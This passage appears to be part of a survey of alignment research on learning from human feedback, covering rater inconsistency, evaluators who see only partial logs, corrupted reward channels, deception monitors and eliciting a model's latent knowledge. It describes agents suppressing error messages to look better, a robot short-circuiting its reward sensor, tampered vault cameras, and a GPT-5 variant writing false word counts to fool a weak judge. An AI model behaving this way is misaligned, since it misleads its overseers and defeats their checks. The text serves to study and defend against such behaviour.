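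### When fast does not mean sure

The method fails if people have different thresholds. Echenique and colleagues show that the estimated threshold approaches the lowest in the population, so the method gives too little weight to cautious people. Suppose half of the raters have a threshold of 1 and prefer Y by 0.5, and half have a threshold of 2 and prefer X by 1. On average, they prefer X by 0.25. An overseer who used a threshold of 1 for everyone would count the cautious raters' preference as only about 0.14, and would wrongly conclude that raters prefer Y by 0.18 on average.

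The overseer cannot learn each person's threshold from one choice per person. If thresholds differ mainly between known groups, such as people using different interfaces, the overseer can estimate one for each group. If thresholds differ only slightly, ignoring the differences causes little error.

Reading time causes another problem, since timing should start only when a person begins to weigh the answers. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and remove a fixed delay by using a third value of λ, but they leave random delays for future work. They suggest including the extra time it takes to read long answers among the features that the model fits.

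### Pooled labels against individual weights

Knowing who gave each label also lets a developer choose how much weight each person gets. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare this with pooling the labels. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, training on pooled labels has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater.

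For the divided group above, copying a random rater selects X 66% of the time, although Y has the higher average reward. Compared with tossing a coin, this lowers the average reward per question by 0.08, while always choosing Y would raise it by 0.25. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying random raters can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This typically happens when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

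This pattern did not appear in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and following a random rater lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. Individual weights don't protect everyone either. Some of the 2,387 people who compared language model responses would be worse off than with random answers, even if the model maximised total welfare. A developer who can link labels to people can set a minimum for each person's welfare, but this lowers average welfare somewhat.

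Pooling has one advantage. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if raters always choose the answer they prefer, no one can gain by misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues had warned that raters can gain by lying about their preferences. The difference seems to come from how the model uses the scores. If it always gives the top-scoring answer, a rater may benefit from marking down a close rival to their favorite. If it answers at random in proportion to the votes on each pair, a false vote only makes the rater's less preferred answer more likely.

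### Labels without a stable preference behind them

All these methods aim to recover preferences, but some raters may not have any. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters have real preferences before deciding how to combine their labels. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference.

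Such inconsistency need not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower out of 100 than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this would produce better reward models. Filtering raters this way might also remove people who sincerely see less harm.

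Repeated questions can expose raters who answer at random, but weighting answers by response time may give those raters more influence, because a quick, careless click is treated as a strong preference. Showing the answers in random order would make such clicks cancel out on average, but they would still lower the estimated threshold, which depends on the fastest choices, and so reduce the weight of careful raters.

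Asking raters the same question again also can't reveal that they interpret it differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Each gives the same answer as before, so their disagreement looks exactly like a lasting difference in values. Personalised models might suit people with different values, but if raters interpret the question differently, the developer should first rewrite it. To find out which problem they have, developers can interview raters about how they understood the instructions, or test statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently.

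## Feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened

A rater with clear, stable preferences can still give misleading feedback if they don't know what they are rating. For example, a coding agent might run hundreds of commands, while the person who scores its work reads only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in this situation. It assumes a single evaluator with fixed values who reads a log and forms beliefs about what happened.

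### The belief matrix

A history is everything that happened in one run of the agent. Its return is how much the evaluator would value it if they knew all of it. Let G list the returns of all possible histories. The belief matrix B has a row for each log and a column for each history, and each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that history after reading that log. BG therefore lists the return the evaluator expects for each log.

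Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares logs using the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns as the scores. The feedback then depends on G only through BG, so even unlimited comparisons would reveal only BG, up to a constant.

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to tidy the files in a project. Logging takes time, so the agent can tidy two files with logging on or three with logging off. It can also do nothing.

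| History | Log | Return if tidying is welcome | Return if tidying is a nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged (two files) | List of files | 4 | 4 |
| Silent (three files) | Empty | 6 | 0 |
| Idle (no files) | Empty | 0 | 6 |

If the evaluator thinks Silent and Idle are equally likely after an empty log, B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½). Both sets of returns then give BG = (4, 3), so either evaluator would prefer the list to the empty log 73% of the time. But one evaluator would most like the agent to tidy three files, and the other would most like it to do nothing.

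The two sets of returns differ by (0, −6, 6), which B turns into zero. The changes that B turns into zero are called its kernel, and here they are (0, t, −t) for any number t. We can predict a non-zero kernel by counting, because there are three unknown returns and only two logs. Lang and colleagues prove that B has a non-zero kernel whenever each history produces one fixed log and at least two histories share a log.

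The kernel can overstate the problem, because some of the changes in it may be impossible. Lang and colleagues assume that a return is the sum of rewards for the states that the agent passes through, possibly discounted. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards into returns, so that its image, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some reward function can produce. Their main theorem is that the feedback determines G up to a constant and the ambiguity

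ker B ∩ im Γ.

If this contains only zero, the returns are identified up to a constant.

### Separating histories that share a log

The files' modification dates would show whether the agent had been silent or idle. If the evaluator saw them, each history would have its own row in B, and comparisons would identify all three returns up to a constant.

A weaker clue can also be enough to identify the returns. Suppose the evaluator sees how long the agent ran, and gives Silent a probability of 2/3 after a long run and 1/3 after a short one. An evaluator who welcomes tidying would then prefer an empty log from a long run to one from a short run 88% of the time, compared with 12% for an evaluator who finds it a nuisance. If the running time moved the probabilities only to 51% and 49%, these figures would be 53% and 47%. The overseer could still identify the returns, but would need about a thousand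 comparisons to distinguish the two evaluators reliably. The overseer has to know what the evaluator believes about a long run, but that belief doesn't have to be correct.

Noisy logs are therefore less of a problem than shared ones. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator correctly identifies the action two thirds of the time. The evaluator expects a value of 0 after one log and 1 after the other, and solving the two equations recovers −1 and 2. But the values can't always be recovered when there are as many logs as histories. In another example there are three of each, and one history produces every log with a probability halfway between those of the other two. The order condition holds, but the rank is only two, so the three values can't be uniquely determined.

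Limits on the possible rewards can also remove the ambiguity, without a new reading. Suppose we know that every tidied file is worth the same amount, r, to the evaluator. Logged is worth 2r, and an empty log is worth 1.5r on average. The feedback shows a gap of 1 between them, so r must be 2 and the returns must be (4, 6, 0). The alternative, (4, 0, 6), is impossible because the first two files would lower the return by 2 in total and the third would lower it by 4, so the files would not all be worth the same amount.

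This solution is fragile. If Silent meant tidying four files, an empty log would be worth 2r on average, the same as the list, so the evaluator would be indifferent between the logs whatever a file was worth. The overseer also can't test the assumption that all files are worth the same, because there is only one measured gap and one unknown. Lang and colleagues describe a better-supported case, in which two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Short and long gaps in the log then lead the evaluator to different beliefs, which is enough to identify both states' rewards.

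### Two software installations

Standard RLHF treats the return an evaluator expects after seeing a log as the true return of whichever history produced that log, without modeling the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues use two examples of an agent that installs software to show what can go wrong.

In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1, and both together are worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure by suppressing error messages subtracts 1 more. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

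Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. Installing openly is worth 3.5 on average, and suppressing errors is worth 3. But when a failure is hidden, the evaluator sees only a silent log, which it considers equally likely to be worth 1 (no failure) or −5 (a failure). Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, and training selects it. Installing openly would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a failure.

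Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means failure values stopping at −4.4. The same evaluator correctly values trying openly at −2.5, so training selects that instead. A less suspicious evaluator would lead training to select hiding, so no level of suspicion leads to the right choice.

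In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. The default settings log only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as not trying. The agent can also choose a long log that confirms success, but this subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes reading it. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, trying it with the default settings is best. Training instead selects stopping after Python if the evaluator assumes that a log without errors means NumPy was installed, and selects the long log if the evaluator doubts this.

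### Why training favours appearances

Both kinds of failure follow from a short calculation. Let J be the average true return of an agent's behaviour and J_obs the average return it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a history, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Standard RLHF with unlimited data selects the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If that behaviour is truly worse than the best one, it must have a larger gap between how good it looks and how good it is. So its E⁺ must be higher than the best behaviour's, or its E⁻ must be lower.

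Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less, like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever standard RLHF selects a suboptimal policy because the optimal one looks worse. The proof assumes that each state produces a fixed observation, but not that the agent intends to deceive anybody. The result also extends to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

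An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If they knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed, they would read every silent log as a failure and value the option at 3, its true value. Evaluators are fooled because training changes the policy while their beliefs stay the same.

The evaluator cannot always compensate by voting strategically either. Suppose tidying is welcome, but 5% of attempts at silent tidying end up as Logged. Trying is still the best choice, with an average return of 5.9. But the agent will do nothing if the evaluator always votes for the empty log, because that guarantees one, and it will choose Logged if they always vote for the list. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which no voting pattern produces the best behaviour.

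### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If the overseer knows B, they can fit rewards to the expected returns instead of treating them as the true returns. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four cases from the installation examples.

| Task and chance of success | Belief after a silent log | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
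| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Long log | Default log | Default log |

Modelling beliefs led to the best choice in three cases, while standard RLHF never did. The theory explains the two NumPy results. A silent log could mean success or stopping, so B has a non-zero kernel, but other logs provide the missing information. Comparing a failed NumPy installation with and without Python gives the value of Python, and therefore of stopping after Python. An evaluator who believes there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success values that log at 0.5 more than stopping after Python. Dividing 0.5 by 10% gives 5, the true value of NumPy.

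The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore reveals only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed, and correspondingly undervalues success with errors left visible, fits the feedback perfectly and encourages the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues regard the correct result in the second CUDA case as luck. Logging the commands as well as their output would distinguish the two kinds of success.

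Correcting for beliefs can do harm when an ambiguity remains. In the tidying example, standard RLHF would choose Logged and get 4 from either evaluator. A system that modelled beliefs correctly but picked the wrong one of the two sets of returns would get 0. To avoid this, it would need a cautious rule for choosing among the returns that fit, such as minimax regret, which favours Logged here.

The experiment also gave the system the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The closer the equations are to repeating one another, the smaller the errors in B must be. Suppose the evaluator gives Silent a probability of 2/3 after a long run and 1/3 after a short one, but the overseer thinks these are 70% and 30%. The overseer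 would then estimate the difference between the returns of Silent and Idle as 5 instead of 6. If the true probabilities were 51% and 49%, a similar error could change the estimate from 6 to 1.5, or to −3, which would reverse the ranking.

### Beliefs about features

Few people could write down B for an agent that runs thousands of commands, and no evaluator has a separate belief about every possible history. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore model beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or is secure. The unknowns become the values of the features, which are usually far fewer than the histories. The overseer needs enough independent readings to determine each value.

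One of their examples concerns a code vulnerability that the evaluator fails to detect. If evaluators never notice vulnerabilities, their feedback contains no information about how bad these are. But a single added observation can make it possible to infer this. Suppose a security scanner points out one vulnerability, and the evaluator's score for the program falls by 6. A system that can detect vulnerabilities itself, and knows which ones the evaluator missed, can apply the same penalty to every vulnerable program. A system that assumed the evaluator noticed everything would average the penalty over all vulnerable programs, so if the evaluator noticed one in four, it would estimate a penalty of only 1.5.

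Lang and Forré also show that the overseer does not need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The overseer can use a larger set of features, as long as the same linear rule converts them into both the features that matter and the evaluator's beliefs about those features. They call this covering the true belief model. A larger set is more likely to cover it but adds unknowns, so the overseer needs more varied feedback to determine them all. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

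They contrast this with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. Used alone, that method doesn't model the supervisor's mistakes. It relies on the strong model's tendency to learn the intended concept instead of those mistakes.

### Feedback that is itself corrupted

So far, the evaluator's feedback has followed a known rule, and only their information was incomplete. The feedback can also be wrong in unknown ways. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

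If the corruption can take any form, the robot can't learn the true rewards, because reversing both the rewards and the corruption leaves every reading the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument reverses goals in a similar way, and it borrowed its worst-case bound from Everitt and colleagues. Some natural restrictions don't help enough. Even if only two states are corrupt, most states are fairly good, and the robot can go anywhere and stay there, it may settle permanently in a corrupt state. With ten states that might be corrupt, it could lose 90% of the achievable reward, even if it treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward.

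The difficulty is that the robot gets readings about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the robot can learn about one state while it is in another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts readings. If the robot gets a reading for each room only while in that room, and reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, the true values for the kitchen and shower could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it gets readings for both rooms while in each room, and they are (0, 1) both times, the true values must be (0, 1), because the readings from at least one room are correct.

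If at most q states are corrupt, the robot can learn every true reward when it can get readings about each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, readings from five states are enough because at least three must be right. Everitt and colleagues think stories about human values could meet this condition, because people can tell them almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations after the robot returns to the laboratory could also meet it. Watching a supervisor act often fails to, because it mostly provides information about nearby states.

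This depends on the corruption coming from where the robot gets the reading, so it suits a faulty sensor better than an ill-informed evaluator. Five people who read the same incomplete log could all make the same mistake, and a majority vote would confirm it.

A robot without decoupled feedback can still limit the damage by choosing at random among many states with high readings, a method called quantilisation. The robot never learns which states are corrupt, but it is unlikely to pick one. It loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward on average if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are common, and the robot can stay in any state it chooses.

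### Tests on language models

Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison, Wen and their colleagues as evidence that language models can learn deceptive behaviour when evaluators see too little or have too little time. There is less evidence that the remedies work on language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that explicit models of evaluators' beliefs do not transfer to open-ended tasks, because somebody has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. They instead use a second language model, the monitor, which reads the agent's full record of actions and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A verifier checks the critique against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt to new forms of deception.

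The penalty for deception has to outweigh what the agent gains by it. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, suppressing errors appears to be worth 1 more than openness, and half the attempts fail. A monitor that caught every hidden failure would have to penalize the agent by more than 2 each time. If it caught half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

The verifier can make some mistakes. It should give the monitor 1 for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −1 for anything else. The rewards for right and wrong answers therefore differ by at least 1, so the monitor still gets more for the right answer if the verifier's average error is always below 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour by both models is then the only equilibrium, if the penalties are large enough and at least one of the best policies is honest.

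In tests on Gemma3-4B and on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. Success without deception improved by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. However, these are small models, and the monitor had the complete record. It could not have exposed anything the record left out.

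Even a complete record may not be enough if the harm comes later. *RLHS* (2025) addresses cases where users mispredict how an AI system's advice will affect them, and proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. The feedback then depends on the simulation's accuracy. An overseer who can get neither a fuller record nor a reliable simulation might ask the model what happened, but this helps only if its answers are truthful.

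## Getting a model to report what it knows

To plan well, an AI system has to predict what its actions will do, so it may already contain the facts missing from an evaluator's log. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not state. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to state this information truthfully even when nobody can check the answer. Their report set out the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

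### The vault and the diamond

In one example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the locks and traps of a vault. Given a plan and recent video from the vault's camera, a predictor generates the video the camera will show if the system follows the plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good.

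The predictor must somehow represent such a theft to predict what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

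At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traps stop the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes the diamond on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
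| The thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | Gone | Safe | None |

Christiano and colleagues describe the difficulty as two reporters having the same training loss, but we can also count how many reporters fit the data. Suppose there are ten situations and people can check seven. The labels fix seven of the reporter's yes-or-no answers and leave three free, so 2³ = 8 reporters fit. Labelling the same seven situations a thousand more times would still leave eight. Mistaken labels would make training favour a human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes, over a direct translator, which doesn't.

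### Better labels

The overseer can try to increase the number of situations people can label. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong, so training will reject it. But a reporter that imitates an ideally careful person, who checks all 100, will get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

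AI assistants could teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, even assuming the assistants are honest. Training gives the predictor whatever knowledge improves its predictions, while the assistants have to find explanations that people can follow, which might take far more computing power. The researchers don't count a solution as a success if it needs much more computing power than the original system. Within that limit, the predictor may know things that nobody has managed to explain to the people who label the data.

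Imitative generalisation is a more speculative proposal that skips the explanations. It searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. But the most predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for working out how such an unfamiliar model corresponds to human concepts.

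### Penalties on the human simulator

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, the overseer can add a penalty to the training objective. Both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, so training will select whichever has the smaller penalty. The penalty relies on an assumption about how the two reporters differ, and it gives the overseer no new reading of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues look for cases where each such assumption fails.

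A complexity penalty can select a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But only the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the model of people takes a million parameters and the dictionary takes 100,000, the penalty selects the translator. If a larger predictor needs a dictionary of two million, the penalty selects the simulator. This could happen if the predictor represented only low-level physics and the reporter had to work out how many people were in the room, though Christiano and colleagues concede that this example "isn't particularly realistic".

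A translator may need less computation than a human simulator because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. However, the translator may need more computation as the predictor grows, and the simulator may need little if the training questions are easy for people to reason about. This is one of the weaker counterexamples. A clever choice of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage, but this remains an open question.

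**Dependence on the predicted video.** A human simulator needs to know what people will see, which the predictor computes last. The overseer could penalise a reporter for the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. A translator could then answer as soon as the predictor had worked out that the thief would take the diamond. But the penalty can fail if the thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe that it is. Here it would answer "safe" before the predictor gets to the theft.

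A translator relies on the details of a particular predictor, while a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. The overseer could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. The check is easy to add if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws that apply to a huge number of atoms.

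**Inconsistency.** Two break-ins might be almost identical except that the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which should make the overseer suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers will pass the overseer's checks. If the predictor is large enough, this might take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight".

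### How much weight the worst case deserves

All of these counterexamples are constructed worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible predictor for which it would fail. They usually assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that link them, although they expect real models to be messier. They use this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

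Critics reply that developers build a reporter from a language model that has learned to predict human text, and so can already imitate many kinds of speaker, including honest ones. Further training mainly strengthens some of these speakers. If the honest speaker starts with a large enough advantage, a few bad labels won't matter.

This reply works better for random mistakes than for systematic ones. Suppose people's false beliefs make 5% of the labels wrong. Truthful answers then match the labels 95% of the time, while answers that simulate human beliefs match 100% of the time. Wherever the two differ, the label matches the simulated belief, so more training on the same labels would erode the advantage of answering truthfully instead of averaging out the errors.

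### Whether any method could come with a guarantee

One argument against automated ontology identification tries to show that no method can safely extend human concepts from a limited set of labels. It derives an implausible result from four premises:

1. The question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, has a true answer in every situation under consideration.
2. The method produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake.
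3. Given correct labels for a set of easy situations, the reporter also says "yes" in at least one situation outside that set.
4. While any situations remain unsettled, the overseer can find a predictor whose computations help with at least one of them.

The new "yes" is correct by premise 2. The overseer can add that situation to the labelled set, train again and get another answer. The process can stop only when no situations remain, so a small set of easy labels would eventually settle every case.

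Some of those cases would require people to revise their concepts. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To determine that mirroring matters for a dog's health but not for a diamond, the method would need information about what people value, and labels about plain facts don't seem to contain it. If the argument is right, no method can satisfy both premise 2 and premise 3. The argument is informal, and its proponents acknowledge that they have no impossibility proof.

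Critics have objected to most of the steps:

- The process may never reach the hard cases. Each round might add only a trivial variation, such as the same video with one more blank frame at the end.
- Premise 2 demands certainty. If each round is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of 100 rounds without a mistake is only 37%. Proponents suggest combining reporters that use different sensors, but these could all make the same mistake.
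- Premise 4 may assume too much. If useful predictors are always available, they could be supplying the information that the argument says is missing.
- A reporter could answer "unclear" in strange cases, and a planner could choose only plans that leave the diamond plainly safe. Proponents reply that recognising a strange case already requires knowledge of people's values, as the dog shows.
- Repetition can't create information. Proponents agree, since they use it only to show that the premises lead somewhere absurd. What remains unclear is how much information the original labels contain.

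A simpler version of the argument avoids repetition. Suppose two possible worlds agree on every label and on everything else the method can read, but in one unlabelled situation the diamond is safe in the first world and gone in the second. A reporter that must never be wrong when it says "safe" can't say it there. This is another case of observational equivalence. The argument doesn't rule out ordinary learning, in which a system trained on photos of cats and dogs usually classifies new photos correctly. But a guarantee requires either an assumption that excludes one of the worlds or a signal that differs between them.

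### Telling mechanisms apart

ARC has looked for such a signal in the reasons behind a good reading. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is one, but after tampering it shows one because somebody made a convincing picture. If these two mechanisms leave different traces inside the predictor, the overseer could reject any plan that leads to a good reading in an unusual way, without translating the predictor's concepts. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy with prime numbers to examine whether such mechanisms can always be told apart.

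If n is prime, then for every whole number a, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Fermat's test checks this for randomly chosen values of a. Most numbers that aren't prime fail, but the Carmichael numbers pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons, just as a real diamond and a fake picture of one produce the same video.

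A better test can distinguish them. When dividing by a prime, only the remainders 1 and −1 have squares that leave 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1, 561 can't be prime.

The analogy suggests two ways the proposal could fail. First, there might be no efficient way to tell some pairs of mechanisms apart. ARC knew of no such pair, but put the chance at only about 20% that a formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Second, an efficient test might exist but be much harder to find than the mechanisms. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they discovered the stronger tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to convert it into a stronger one automatically.

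If no efficient test exists, the earlier methods fail too, because no reward can train a reporter to make a distinction it cannot compute. The overseer would then have to use other facts about tampering. One option is to add enough sensors that fooling them all is harder than protecting the diamond. ARC is wary of relying on this, since the most capable systems would keep searching for ways to tamper and only stronger defences would stop them. Another option is to make accidental tampering very unlikely and look for signs that a system is tampering on purpose.

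*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the vault problem into tests for language models. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome. When all the measurements are good, a detector must tell whether the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were far from solving them all.

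### Consistency as an added signal

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a signal that needs no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's internal record of what is true should be consistent between them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A probe, which is a simple function of the model's activations, gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

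(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

For n questions there are 2n probabilities, but consistency supplies only n equations. The second term pushes each pair to (1, 0) or (0, 1), which leaves 2ⁿ patterns of answers with a perfect score, or 1,024 for ten questions. One pattern contains all the right answers, another reverses every one of them, and another has "yes" wherever the question contains an irrelevant word such as "banana". Only the probe's simplicity narrows these down, because it limits the probe to features that are easy to read from the activations.

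Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and found that such methods tend to pick out whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is whether they end in yes or no, and then implicitly assumes that knowledge is the next most prominent feature.

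Recent tests suggest that this assumption often fails. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy labelled questions. On political claims, most methods detected political leaning instead of truth. On a mix of mathematics problems and political opinions, one method ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct. Performance also often fell when the training data contained few or no examples of the behaviour the overseer wanted to detect.

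Combining consistency with labels from an easy task sometimes helped, as did averaging over several probes, but no technique was reliable on all the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Models that know more than they say

To measure whether a method recovers latent knowledge, researchers need a model that knows an answer and doesn't give it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors in some contexts and answer correctly in others. Probes could often recover the right answer from a model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets, and found that methods with and without access to the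 models' internals helped auditors uncover the secrets.

Artificially trained secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The study used 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts, and checked how many facts each model revealed over ten answers per question. Fine-tuning one model to be honest about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must already have known the facts. None of the methods tested eliminated false answers.

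It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, possibly by weakening the censorship. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes a related experiment in which training changed a model's answers to the same 90 questions by the same amount whether the training labels were true or false. The test also can't distinguish between the two reporters in the vault example, because people already know these facts, so a reporter that simulates a well-informed person would give the right answers too.

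### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answered a request and then wrote a confession listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed them. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, that share would be 22%.

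In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, for instance by writing false word counts after its sentences. But its confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly every failure. OpenAI suggests that confessing is the easier strategy because a judge can check an admitted fault more easily than it can search for every possible one.

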